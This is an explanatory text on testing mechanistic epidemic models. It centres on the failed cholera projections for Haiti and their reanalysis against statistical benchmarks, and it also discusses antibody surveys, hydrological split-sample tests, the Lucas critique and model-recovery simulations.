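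Lee, Chao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving coordinated national immunity and cholera elimination in Haiti through vaccination*, asked whether vaccination could eliminate cholera there. (Elizabeth Lee is also the first author, with different co-authors, of the study that fitted five cholera models to one another's simulated data.) Four teams that had already modeled cholera in Haiti took part, all using the health ministry's weekly case reports up to January 12, 2019. They all assumed that the vaccine initially gave adults 76% protection and children under five less than half of that, and that it gave none after five years. Each team made its other modeling decisions independently.

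| Model | Team | Population | Seasons | Spread through water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Johns Hopkins | One national population, with random variation | Flexible curve | No |
| Deterministic | Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center and University of Florida | Ten departments (Haiti's main regions), no random variation | Smooth yearly wave | Yes |
| Lausanne | Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne | Ten departments, with random variation | Rainfall | Yes |
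| Agent-based | Institute for Disease Modeling | Simulated individuals on a 1 km grid | Rainfall | Yes |

The teams had a lot of freedom, because nobody has good measurements of how cholera spreads through water. Fung (2014), in *Cholera transmission dynamic models for public health practitioners*, lists the rates of contact with contaminated water that modelers have used, ranging from 0.00001 to 1 per day.

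Each team simulated ten years under six scenarios. The largest campaign needed about 21 million vaccine doses, when the world was receiving about 23 million a year. A run counted as eliminating cholera if it had fewer than one infection, reported or not, over at least 52 consecutive weeks. The table gives the lowest and highest results from the four models after five years.

| Scenario | Chance of elimination | Infections prevented |
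|---|---|---|
| No new vaccination | 0–18% | |
| Two worst-affected departments, over 2 years | 0–33% | 13–58% |
| Three departments, over 2 years | 0–72% | 29–80% |
| Whole country, over 5 years | 0–95% | 37–86% |
| Whole country, over 2 years | 35–100% | 58–95% |
| Whole country, over 2 years, 95% coverage | 88–100% | 80–94% |

Only a rapid nationwide campaign gave cholera a chance of disappearing in all four models. Lee and colleagues concluded that elimination was unlikely without bolder action.

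On a graph, the simulations resembled the recorded epidemic. Their 95% intervals contained the actual counts for the last year of data, but the intervals were so wide that this was an easy test. Haiti reported 37 cases in the final week. The deterministic model's median for that week was 20, with an interval of 0 to 877, and the agent-based model's median was 832, with an interval of 0 to 1,004. The share of Haitians still susceptible was not observed directly, and the models' estimates of it ranged from 40% to 93%.

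### More than three years without a confirmed case

The cases stopped almost as soon as the projections began. *Toward Cholera Elimination, Haiti* (Rebaudet, Dély and colleagues, 2021) reports that a laboratory last found the epidemic strain in a patient's sample on February 4, 2019. The next 5,223 samples, up to July 2021, were all negative. There had been no nationwide vaccination campaign, and earlier vaccinations still protected only about 2.4% of the population in 2019.

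Cholera's disappearance doesn't refute a model in which it had an 18% chance of disappearing. But in the agent-based model that chance was zero, and the teams had projected many cases without new vaccination.

Lee and colleagues knew about the quiet period when they published in July 2020. They pointed out that unrest and fuel shortages had hampered surveillance, that the standard stool test misses some infections, and that in their simulations cholera could vanish from the reports and then return. The argument about the stool test weakened as negative samples accumulated. If 1% of the sampled patients had had cholera and the test had caught only half of them, the chance that all 5,223 samples would test negative would have been less than one in a billion. Infected people in places that sent few samples could still have gone unnoticed.

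According to Wheeler and colleagues, critics wrote to the journal, blaming unrealistic models in one letter and unrealistic criteria for elimination in another. Lee, Ternier and colleagues (2020) replied in *Cholera in Haiti* that they disagreed with most of the concerns.

Rebaudet and colleagues credit the disappearance largely to rapid-response teams, which from July 2013 visited the households and neighbors of people with suspected cholera. A full visit included spraying the house with chlorine, teaching people about cholera, handing out soap and chlorine tablets, and giving antibiotics to close contacts. The teams made about one visit for every ten suspected cases in 2013, and 1.7 for every case in 2018. Rebaudet and colleagues argue that these visits must have mattered, because few people had been vaccinated and access to clean water had barely improved. The rising ratio is weak evidence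 by itself, since a fall in cases for any reason would raise it, and the number of visits halved between 2016 and 2018.

All four models assumed that nothing except vaccination would change, so none could project the effect of a response that kept improving.

The agent-based model may also have been too pessimistic about elimination because, as one of its developers explains in *Mathematical Modeling of Endemic Cholera Transmission* (Chao, 2021), the team deliberately calibrated it to keep cholera going until at least 2018. For example, suppose that cholera has either a 20% or a 1% chance of dying out in each dry season, and that both figures seem equally plausible at first. If cholera survives eight dry seasons, the probability that the 1% figure is correct rises to about 85%, and the overall chance that cholera dies out in the next dry season is about 4%. A modeler who accepts only a setting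 in which cholera nearly always survives would put that chance at 1%.

### Comparing the models with a benchmark

Wheeler and colleagues reanalyzed all the models except the agent-based one, using the same case reports. They compared each with a benchmark, a simple statistical model with no mechanism. Their benchmark predicts this week's count from last week's:

$$m_n=a+b\,y_{n-1}.$$

Here $y_{n-1}$ is last week's number of reported cases and $m_n$ is the expected number this week. The actual count varies around $m_n$ with variance $m_n+m_n^2/\varphi$, and $a$, $b$ and $\varphi$ are fitted to the data. For the models that divide Haiti into departments, Wheeler and colleagues fitted a separate benchmark to each department.

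They argue that a mechanistic model needn't beat every benchmark, because benchmarks only have to fit the data, but that a model that does much worse than the benchmarks is missing something substantial. None of the 32 papers in their review that used dynamic models of the Haitian epidemic had compared its model with a benchmark.

They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, $\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the likelihood. Lower scores are better. Scores are comparable only within a column of the table, because models in different columns cover different data or use the earliest reports differently.

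| | National | Deterministic | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 6,102 | 58,747 | 67,723 |
| New fit | 5,486 | 43,927 | 34,734 |
| Benchmark | 5,585 | 36,961 | 35,945 |

All three original fits were worse than the benchmark. The comparison is unfair to the Lausanne model, because its team fitted it only to data from March 2014 onward and left out two years of reports from the Ouest department. Even on the data the team used, the new fit raised the log-likelihood from −9,721 to −7,220.

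The new national model beat its benchmark by 99 points. Averaged over about 430 weeks, it assigned each week's count roughly 12% more probability than the benchmark did, after the penalty for extra parameters. The deterministic model still did much worse than the benchmark, on average assigning a department's weekly count less than half as much probability.

### What changed in each model

Most of the national model's gain came from a longer search for the best-fitting parameter values. Particle-filter estimates of the likelihood are noisy, and a short search can stop far from the best fit. Wheeler and colleagues also let transmission vary at random, which the original team had ruled out, and let it rise or fall steadily over the years. The original team had based its projections on many sets of parameter values, weighted equally, although some were probably several hundred log-likelihood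 units worse than others. A gap of 100 units makes the data about $10^{43}$ times less probable under the worse set.

The original deterministic model had two phases with separate parameters, and the hidden states of the two phases didn't agree where they met in March 2014. Its team had also fitted it by least squares on the raw counts, so weeks with many cases dominated the fit. Suppose a model predicts 12,000 cases in a week with 10,000, and 250 in a week with 50. The squared error is 100 times larger for the busy week, even though the prediction for the quiet week is five times the actual count. On a logarithmic scale, the quiet week's squared error is almost 80 times larger. Accuracy in quiet weeks is important for judging whether cholera will disappear, so Wheeler and colleagues fitted one continuous model to the logarithms of the counts. They also let the timing of the seasonal peak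 vary.

The Lausanne team couldn't fit its model as written, because no available method could handle ten connected departments. It fitted each department separately, using the recorded cases in the others as an input, then put the resulting parameter values into the connected model to make projections. Those values were almost certainly not the best ones for the connected model. Wheeler and colleagues fitted the connected model directly, with a newer form of the particle filter, and used nearly all the data.

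Wheeler and colleagues also removed a change in the measurement model. In the original Lausanne fit, the share of symptomatic cases that officials reported fell from 97% to 9.7% on January 1, 2018. The Lausanne team attributed this to a new case definition, but Wheeler and colleagues found no evidence for such a drastic drop. Haiti recorded 13,681 suspected cases in 2017 and 3,777 in 2018. At those reporting rates, the true numbers would be about 14,100 and 38,900, so cholera would have nearly tripled in a year when reports fell by 72%. A model fitted this way can match the fall in reports without reproducing the decline in cholera.

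Another change came from checking how probable the Lausanne model made each week's count. The probabilities were unusually low around October 2016, when Hurricane Matthew struck Haiti, especially in the Sud department. The model already linked transmission to rainfall, but not strongly enough to match the surge in cases. Wheeler and colleagues added a temporary rise in transmission through water in Sud and Grand'Anse, the two departments the hurricane hit hardest, and the log-likelihood rose by about 216 units. The date and path of the storm gave a reason for adding this term that was independent of the improved fit, which is bound to occur when a term is added where a model fails.

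The Lausanne model beat its benchmark overall, but its results were weak where cholera was most common. Four departments (Artibonite, Centre, Nord and Ouest) had more than 77% of the reported cases. The benchmark had a higher likelihood than the model in Artibonite and Nord, and was only slightly behind in the other two. The model did much better in departments that often reported no cases. After a week with no cases, a benchmark that uses only a department's own count has little basis for predicting a resurgence, while the model allows infection to arrive from elsewhere.

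### The new projections

Lee and colleagues ran their models forward from the start of the epidemic. Wheeler and colleagues instead started the national and Lausanne models from the hidden state inferred at the latest observation. This isn't possible with the deterministic model.

The conclusion changed drastically when the models were refitted. Wheeler and colleagues report that each one then predicted with moderate probability that cholera would disappear from Haiti. For the deterministic model, this can only refer to its projected course, because a model without random variation gives no probability of elimination.

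The original simulations also suggest that the starting point mattered. The runs that agreed with the latest data, with no cases in 2019 and 2020, also stayed free of cholera until 2022. But Wheeler and colleagues changed both the fits and the starting point, so their projections don't show how much each change contributed. The projections also leave out uncertainty about the parameter values, because they use only the best-fitting ones. Wheeler and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate methods, not to advise on policy.

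Of the three models from the original study that Wheeler and colleagues reanalyzed, the deterministic one had given the projections closest to cholera's actual disappearance, although its fit score was far worse than its benchmark's.

### Warnings in the fitted models

The refitted deterministic model estimates that immunity after cholera lasts $1.4\times10^{11}$ years, with a 95% interval from 1,410 years to infinity. Immunity actually lasts several years. Wheeler and colleagues explain that the model fits best when the number of susceptible people falls steadily, which it can't do if people regain susceptibility. The real decline may have had other causes that the model leaves out, such as local vaccination and the rapid-response teams, in which case the fit reproduced their effect by making immunity permanent. The same model estimates that cholera does not spread directly between people,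 which Wheeler and colleagues also treat as a sign of misspecification.

In the refitted national model, part of the decline in cases comes from a 7.3% fall in transmission over the epidemic (95% interval 1.8% to 17.9%). A fall in reporting might also have produced a downward trend. Wheeler and colleagues did not fit a version with falling reporting for comparison, because other evidence suggested that reporting had stayed level or improved. Separate studies also indicated that the rapid-response teams had reduced transmission. Wheeler and colleagues add that better hygiene, or anything else that changed steadily over those years, could explain the trend equally well.

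Their choice is reasonable, partly because the two explanations need changes of very different sizes. A 7% fall in reporting lowers recorded cases by 7%, while a 7% fall in transmission compounds with each round of infection. If each case had been infecting exactly one other person, that fall in transmission would halve the number of cases in about ten rounds, though a growing number of susceptible people would eventually slow the decline. Still, the estimate of 7.3% depends on the assumption that reporting was constant. The refitted models also disagree about the level of reporting, which is estimated at 68% of symptomatic cases in the national model and 98% in the Lausanne model. Case reports alone often can't settle such questions, because of the problem of identifiability.

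Wheeler and colleagues compared the share of susceptible people, a hidden state in the Lausanne model, in runs from the initial conditions with the share inferred by the particle filter, which corrects the model with each week's reports. At the start of the epidemic, the susceptible share fell much faster in the uncorrected runs than in the filter's estimates. The model therefore tends to produce larger outbreaks than Haiti recorded. A projection starts from a corrected state but receives no further corrections, so this tendency can return.

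The national model describes the seasons with a flexible curve, and its estimated transmission rose and fell much as rainfall does in Haiti. Earlier studies had also linked cholera there to rain. Because the model was fitted without rainfall data, this agreement is better evidence for it than another close match to the case counts would be. The agreement supports the model's account of the seasons but not its explanation of the long decline.

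### Hindsight and the return of cholera

The reanalysis showed that the original teams' models, with modest changes, could fit the data better than the teams' own fits had. The projections therefore failed partly because of the fitting and the starting point, and the failure alone is not good evidence against the mechanisms in the models.

The better fits did not establish why cholera declined. The national model fits the decline partly through falling transmission, while the deterministic model fits it through permanent immunity. If the rapid-response teams had reduced transmission, disbanding them could let cholera return, but if most people were permanently immune, the teams would no longer be needed.

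Wheeler and colleagues also knew the outcome before they began. They fitted the models only to data up to January 2019, so cholera's disappearance did not enter the likelihood. But someone who knows the right answer may look harder for problems in a model that gives the wrong one, and may stop looking once the projection seems right. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge the benefit of hindsight, and say that other models might fit well and still predict poorly.

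Even without hindsight, a single disappearance would be limited evidence. If a refitted model had given it a 50% chance and the original model 10%, the disappearance would multiply the odds in favor of the refitted model by five.

Cholera then returned to Haiti, where the health ministry confirmed two cases on October 2, 2022, according to the article *Cholera in Haiti*. By December 20, there were 18,469 suspected cases and 324 deaths. If the bacterium had been spreading undetected since 2019, Haiti had probably never eliminated cholera by the definition that Lee and colleagues used, and the low chances of elimination they projected without vaccination were more accurate than they had seemed. If someone brought it in from abroad, the outbreak is weaker evidence about the projections, which concerned transmission within Haiti.

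Cholera's return is hardest to reconcile with the refitted deterministic model. That model has no births, and recovered people stay immune, so the number of susceptible people hardly ever rises. Once cholera had faded for lack of people to infect, a new introduction should not have caused another large outbreak.

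## Evidence that separates rival mechanisms

The refitted models of Haiti's epidemic explain the same decline in cases in different ways, one by permanent immunity and another partly by falling transmission. More weeks of case reports would do little to show which explanation is right. Blood samples could help, because they contain evidence of unreported infections.

### Measuring infections with antibodies

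Most infections leave antibodies in the blood for months, even in people who never felt ill. In an antibody survey, researchers test blood from a representative sample of the population to estimate what share has caught the disease.

In the earlier example of a town of 1,000,000 people with 79,700 reported cases, either about 80% of residents caught the disease and nobody changed their behavior, or about 16% did and something cut transmission sharply. In a random sample of 400 people, about 320 would have antibodies in the first case and 64 in the second. Sampling error is only about plus or minus four percentage points, so a small survey would be enough to tell the two cases apart. If the survey finds about 16%, it can't show whether fear, closure orders or the weather cut transmission.

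Finger, Lemaitre and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the proportion of undetected cholera infections from serological and clinical surveillance*, analyzed such a survey from Grande Saline, a Haitian commune of 21,131 people. Officials recorded 3,880 suspected cholera cases in the first six months of the epidemic, equal to 18.4% of the population. At the end of that period, a survey team took blood from about 2,500 people aged two and over and had each sample's titer measured. The titer is how far the blood can be diluted before it stops killing cholera bacteria. Titers peak within two weeks of infection and then fall. Finger and colleagues modeled this rise and fall to estimate each person's probability of having caught cholera, which was 18.5% for a titer of 40 and 86% for a titer of 320.

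An estimated 52.6% of the population had caught cholera (95% interval 49.4% to 55.7%). There were 3.2 infections for every reported case among people aged five and over, but only 0.9 among children aged two to four. This is probably because officials counted any acute watery diarrhea as suspected cholera, and young children often get it from other causes.

Overall, officials recorded about 35 cases for every 100 infections, but this figure alone doesn't determine what share of people with symptoms they recorded. That share is 68% in the refitted national model and 98% in the Lausanne model. Either would agree with the survey, the first if 51% of infections caused symptoms and the second if 36% did. The survey team also asked about illness, and 20.6% of participants reported watery diarrhea since the outbreak began. That is only slightly more than the 18.4% in the official count, which suggests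 that officials missed few people with symptoms. The result is closer to the Lausanne model's estimate, although it covers one commune in the epidemic's first six months and relies on people's memories.

An antibody survey needs its own measurement model, which can be wrong. Finger and colleagues modeled the rise and fall of titers using data from patients in Bangladesh, most of them adults with severe cholera. If mild infections raise titers less, the survey missed some, and the true share infected is above 52.6%. The survey estimate is also not fully independent of the case reports, because Finger and colleagues used the reports to estimate when people caught cholera.

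The ratio of infections to reported cases can't be carried over from one place to another. *Estimating the Transmission Potential of Symptomatic and Asymptomatic Cholera Cases* (Smith, Lessler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in a Bangladeshi community that found more than 2,000 unreported infections for every reported case.

### Comparing case counts with genomes

Bacteria mutate as they spread, so the number of differences between two patients' samples shows roughly how long ago their infections had a common source. In a fast-growing epidemic, two randomly chosen infections usually trace back to a common source near the start, while in a stable one that source tends to be more recent. Genomes therefore contain information about transmission even when officials miss most cases.

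In *Congruity of genomic and epidemiological data in modelling of local cholera outbreaks* (2024), Wilinski, Castro and colleagues fitted the same model twice to data from three cities in northwestern Argentina. One fit used case counts from 1992 to 1998, and the other used 186 genomes from a single season, November 1992 to March 1993. In the model, some infected people have no symptoms, and only they carry cholera from city to city. The brackets in the table show one standard deviation either way for the case-count fit and 95% intervals for the genome fit.

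| | Case counts | Genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, two smaller cities | 0.157 (0.144–0.170) | 0.161 (0.160–0.162) |
| Transmission rate, larger city | 0.155 (0.148–0.162) | 0.163 (0.162–0.164) |
| Share of infections without symptoms | 0.32 (0.04–0.60) | 0.94 (0.85–0.99) |

The transmission rates are close, but the estimates of infections without symptoms differ widely. There are about 1.5 infections for each person with symptoms by the first estimate and about 17 by the second. Wilinski and colleagues think the short fitting period is partly responsible. In a model fitted to one season, nearly everyone can be infected, because no susceptible people have to remain for the next year's outbreak. When they fitted only one year of case counts, the estimated share without symptoms rose in the same way.

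They also warn that the genetic intervals are too narrow, because they held most other parameters at or near the values from the case counts to keep the computation manageable. The two fits therefore share a seasonal pattern and a starting state, which makes their agreement on transmission weaker evidence. They also use the same equations, so an error in the equations could affect both estimates without making them disagree. For example, the model has no separate term for contaminated water, so the agreement can't show whether cholera spread that way.

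### The route of the water

Hydrologists face the same difficulty with rivers, and in 2006 James Kirchner argued that their models should get the right answers for the right reasons. Hydrologists can distinguish models that send rain along different routes by measuring something inside the system, such as a natural tracer. If the tracer's concentration is 12 units in the rain, 8 in the water already in the soil and 9 in the river at its peak, then a quarter of the river's water at the peak is new rain. A model in which nearly all of that water is new is then wrong, however well it matches the flow. The calculation can be wrong if the river also receives water from an unsampled source.

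### Fitting on wet years and testing on dry ones

Another way to separate models is to test them under conditions different from those of the fit. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a hierarchy of tests for river models, with more demanding tests for more demanding uses. The routine test is to fit a model to part of the record and check it against the rest. A model that will be used in a changed climate should undergo a differential split-sample test. Guilpart and colleagues (2021), in *Combining split-sample testing and HMM to assess hydrological models*, describe this as dividing the record into independent periods with different characteristics, then fitting on one and testing on the others.

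Here are two invented models of a river. In the first, 40% of the rain reaches the river. In the second, plants and evaporation take 600 mm a year, and the rest reaches the river. The table gives rain and flow in millimeters a year over the river's catchment.

| Rain | Flow if 40% reaches the river | Flow if 600 mm is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 420 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 950 | 380 | 350 |
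| 700 | 280 | 100 |

A modeler with data only from wet years, with 950 to 1,050 mm of rain, may be unable to choose between the rival mechanisms, because errors in measuring rain and flow can easily exceed 30 mm. In a year with 700 mm of rain, their predictions differ by 180 mm.

Klemeš said that passing all of these tests was necessary for a model to be adequate, but not sufficient. Testing a model on dry years with 700 mm of rain doesn't show how it would perform at 500 mm. A failure is also ambiguous, because many sets of parameter values may fit the wet years about equally well, and one that the fitting procedure didn't pick might have passed on the dry years too.

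Some hydrologists would stop splitting the record. According to a summary in Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Shen and colleagues compared 50 ways of splitting it in 2022 and found that models fitted to all the available data almost always did best. This is a good reason to fit the final model to the full record. But testing whether a model's structure holds up in dry years still requires keeping some of those years out of the fit. The model can be refitted to all the data afterwards.

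### When people respond to the policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasting models are unreliable for comparing policies. The equations in these models describe people's decisions, which, unlike a river's flow, depend on expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, so a relation fitted under the old policy may fail under the new one.

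One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency of output to be high when inflation is high. Sellers see the price of their own product rise, and can't immediately tell whether their product has become more valuable or all prices are rising. They produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. In simplified form,

$$y=y^*+a(\pi-\pi^e),$$

where $y$ is output, $y^*$ is its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is expected inflation. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In years with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and an equation fitted to many such years forecasts well. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4% and the gain disappears, while the fitted equation still predicts extra output of 1% every year.

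Lucas also worked out how large the error could be for a tax credit on new machines. If we ignore taxes on profits, a \$100 machine costs \$29 a year to own when the interest rate is 14% and wear is 15% a year. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price of machines both this year and next, so the yearly cost falls by 10%, or \$2.90.

If the credit instead lasts only one year at a time and returns about every five years, a firm buying in a year with the credit pays \$90, or \$102.60 with interest, and ends the year with a machine worth \$85, for a cost of \$17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is \$30.70, because the credit may return the next year and lower the machine's value. Introducing the credit therefore saves the firm \$13.10, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. In an extreme case, Lucas put the ratio at about 7. An estimate that treated the credit as permanent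 would understate its effect by that factor.

Lucas did not dispute that the economic models of the time forecast well over short periods, but pointed out that forecasters kept adjusting the constants in their equations to recent errors. Like a particle filter, these corrections keep a model close to the data without making its equations right, and forecasters can't make them in advance for an untried policy. The same objection applies to the strength of people's response to deaths, as fitted to the spring of 2020, because people who have a vaccine may react less to the same death toll.

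Economists responded by building forward-looking models, which explicitly represent the expectations of households and firms. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether the parameters of such models stay the same when policy changes. Using data from 1966 to 1997, they compared the parameters of small models of inflation and output before and after October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy. A low p-value means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the parameters had stayed the same.

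| Model | p-value |
|---|---|
| Backward-looking, based on past values only | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | less than 0.00000000000001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.0015 |

The models that showed signs of instability were the ones economists had designed to withstand the change, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The simple forward-looking model fitted badly throughout, and its instability came entirely from shifts in the average levels of inflation and output. For the model with persistent shocks, a simulation-based version of the test gave a p-value of 0.11. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it, the backward-looking model also showed some instability. Still, nothing in their results favors the forward-looking models, so writing a mechanism into a model's equations does not guarantee that the model will hold up under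 new conditions.

A model that remains stable may not have faced a large enough change. Estrella and Fuhrer note that stability across past shifts doesn't ensure stability in future ones.

### Looking for places where the predictions differ

Researchers can test rival models without waiting for a change of policy if they find an observation that the models predict differently. To separate the effect of fear from that of closure orders, they might compare two counties under the same statewide order. Suppose 40 people per million die each day in the first county and 2 per million in the second, and the fear model assumes that transmission halves at 20 daily deaths per million. That model predicts that transmission falls to 33% of normal in the first county and 91% in the second. If only the order matters, transmission falls equally in both. Researchers could use records of people's movements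 to check which prediction is closer.

This comparison fails to separate the two models if people in the quieter county respond to the statewide death toll, because the fear model also predicts the same drop in both counties. A modeler should decide which death toll people respond to before looking at the movement records. A county whose order expired on a fixed date while local and statewide deaths were still high would be a better test, because the fear model predicts that contacts stay low there and the closure model predicts that they rise.

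Deliberate interventions can also separate explanations, especially if officials randomly choose which places receive them. But a successful intervention is informative only if some rival explanations predicted it would fail. In the earlier example of two towns with identical case reports, a modeler could tell which town the reports came from by giving out 100,000 vaccine doses, but not by halving contacts, which would stop the epidemic in both.

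Unlike case counts, household studies can distinguish cholera transmission by people with symptoms from transmission by people without them, because researchers know who was exposed to whom. Smith and colleagues reanalyzed two studies in Dhaka that had followed 481 cholera patients and 784 members of their households for 30 days, using swabs, blood tests and questions about symptoms. They estimated that a household member's daily risk of catching cholera was 2.6% from an infected person with symptoms, 1.6% from one without, and 1.0% from sources outside the household.

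The odds of catching cholera from someone without symptoms were 0.60 times the odds from someone with them, but the 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 3.23. People without symptoms could therefore be anywhere from about a ninth to about three times as infectious as people with them, which is too wide a range to settle the question. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference, but that is not evidence that the two groups are equally infectious.

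The researchers had checked their method on ten simulated datasets of 500 households each, and the 95% intervals for the infection risks always contained the true value. This supports the calculation, but very wide intervals would pass the same check. Before collecting new data, researchers can use such simulations to find out how many households they need for an interval narrow enough to rule out one of the explanations.

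### Model recovery before data collection

The same idea works for comparing whole models. Suppose a modeler plans to compare three explanations for a slow decline in deaths. Before looking at real data, they simulate 100 epidemics from each, fit all three models to every epidemic, and record which model scores best. The table gives invented results.

| True cause in the simulation | Fear model wins | Closure model wins | Weather model wins |
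|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Closure orders | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Warm weather | 25 | 15 | 60 |

A win for the weather model is stronger evidence than a win for the fear model, even though the fear model wins 80% of the time when fear is the true cause. Only 80 of the fear model's 150 wins come from epidemics that fear slowed, so if the three causes were equally likely beforehand, a win raises the probability of fear to 53%. The weather model wins only 75 times, but 60 of those wins are correct, so a win would raise the probability of weather to 80%.

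Wilson and Collins call the first kind of table a confusion matrix. It gives the probability that each model wins if a particular model is true. Researchers usually want the probability that each model is true if a particular model wins, which Wilson and Collins call an inversion matrix. It can be calculated from the confusion matrix with Bayes' rule, but it also depends on how plausible each cause was beforehand. If the modeler had given closure orders a probability of 60%, fear 30% and weather 10%, a win for fear would raise its probability only to 45%.

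A table like this can help a modeler choose which data to collect. The modeler might simulate records of people's movements as well as deaths, and find that the fear model now wins only 10 times when closure orders are the cause and 10 times when weather is. If it still wins 80 times when fear is the cause, a win would raise the probability that fear is the cause from one third to 80%.

The results also depend on how the modeler generates the simulations. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of learning, simulated 1,000 datasets from each of seven models and fitted every model to every dataset. For several parameters, it excluded values too close to zero, because a complex model with a parameter near zero behaves like a simpler one. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the results give little information about how often the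 analysis would detect a weak effect.

Simulated datasets should also be as small and noisy as the real one will be. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others*, researchers simulated 200 datasets from each of three models, each dataset matching the real experiment's participants, task and trials, and could tell all three models apart.

Model recovery covers only the models the researchers thought of, and Wilson and Collins point out that infinitely many others are missing from the comparison. Modelers can reduce this problem by simulating causes that none of the fitted models represents. Suppose the fear model in the first table also won 70 times out of 100 when people stayed at home because of news from abroad. With four equally likely causes, a win for the fear model would raise the probability of fear from 25% to only 36%.

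### Levels of plausibility

Researchers also need a way to state how far their evidence goes. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, propose a scale for this in simulations of societies, especially those in which large language models simulate the people. They worry that such a simulation can produce a familiar social pattern without producing it the way people do. Each level adds a requirement to the one before.

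| Level | What the modeler provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors |
| 1 | A defined pattern that the simulation reproduces | An invented study in which language models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, with a statement of which parts of the simulation stand for which parts of the world | Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which mild preferences for similar neighbors divide a city |
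| 3 | Evidence that bears on the hypothesis and could count against it | A simulation of Anasazi farming households from 800 to 1350, with harvests reconstructed from tree rings and soils |

Schelling's model stops at level 2 because the strength of the preferences doesn't come from data. Above level 3, Zhao and colleagues place an unreachable level, Ω (omega), for a simulation known to contain the complete mechanism. They don't regard lower levels as worse, since a level 1 model may be all a forecaster needs.

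Zhao and colleagues say that their ideas are not specific to language models, and three of their four examples don't involve one. The first three levels apply easily to epidemics. A baseline that repeats last week's deaths can reach level 1 at most. The fear model reaches level 2 when the modeler states that the response term represents people cutting their contacts, and it could reach level 3 with movement records.

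Level 3 is less useful because it covers so much. The original cholera models for Haiti drew on outside evidence about the vaccine, and two of them used rainfall records, so they arguably qualified for level 3, yet their projections failed. A model's level describes what kind of claim people use it to make and whether evidence supports any part of that claim, but not how probable the claim is. Zhao and colleagues treat level 3 as a gradient and acknowledge that its criteria need refining.

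Raters also have trouble applying the scale. When two reviewers independently rated 15 published simulations, their weighted kappa was 0.207, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After Zhao and colleagues clarified the rules, agreement on the simulated societies rose only to 0.255, even with the same two reviewers. Zhao and colleagues then turned the scale into a checklist, which is probably its best use.

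They also found a common mistake in the published simulations. Researchers showed that a single simulated person behaved realistically, for example in deciding whether to share fake news, and treated this as evidence that the whole simulation explained how fake news spreads. Epidemic modelers can make the same mistake. A survey in which frightened people say they stayed home supports one part of the fear model, but it doesn't show that enough people stayed home to slow a state's epidemic.

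### Wording the claim

The table suggests wordings for four kinds of evidence about fear and the slow decline in deaths. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A matched pattern | "When we ran the fitted models from the start of the wave, 41% of runs with a response to deaths declined at least as slowly as the real epidemic, against 0.2% of runs with constant contacts. We did not test closure orders or warmer weather." |
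| A better score | "One to four weeks ahead, the model with a response to deaths had a weighted interval score 15% lower than the constant-contact model and 5% lower than a baseline that repeats the latest count. We did not check its estimates of infections or contacts." |
| A measured hidden quantity | "An antibody survey found that 8% of residents had caught the virus (95% interval 6% to 10%). The model with a response to deaths had estimated 9%, and the constant-contact model 60%. A shortage of susceptible people therefore did not end the wave, but the survey cannot separate fear from closure orders." |
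| A successful intervention | "Officials published daily local death counts in 20 randomly chosen counties. Contacts there fell 12% below those in 20 other counties, as the fear model had predicted. Publishing the counts reduced contacts. We infer that fear also reduced them in the first wave, assuming that people responded to deaths in the same way then." |

The wording for the intervention claims separately that people respond to published death counts and that this response was the main reason they stayed at home in the first wave, because the experiment directly tests only the first claim. People may respond to the counts now even if they stayed at home then mainly because the government told them to.
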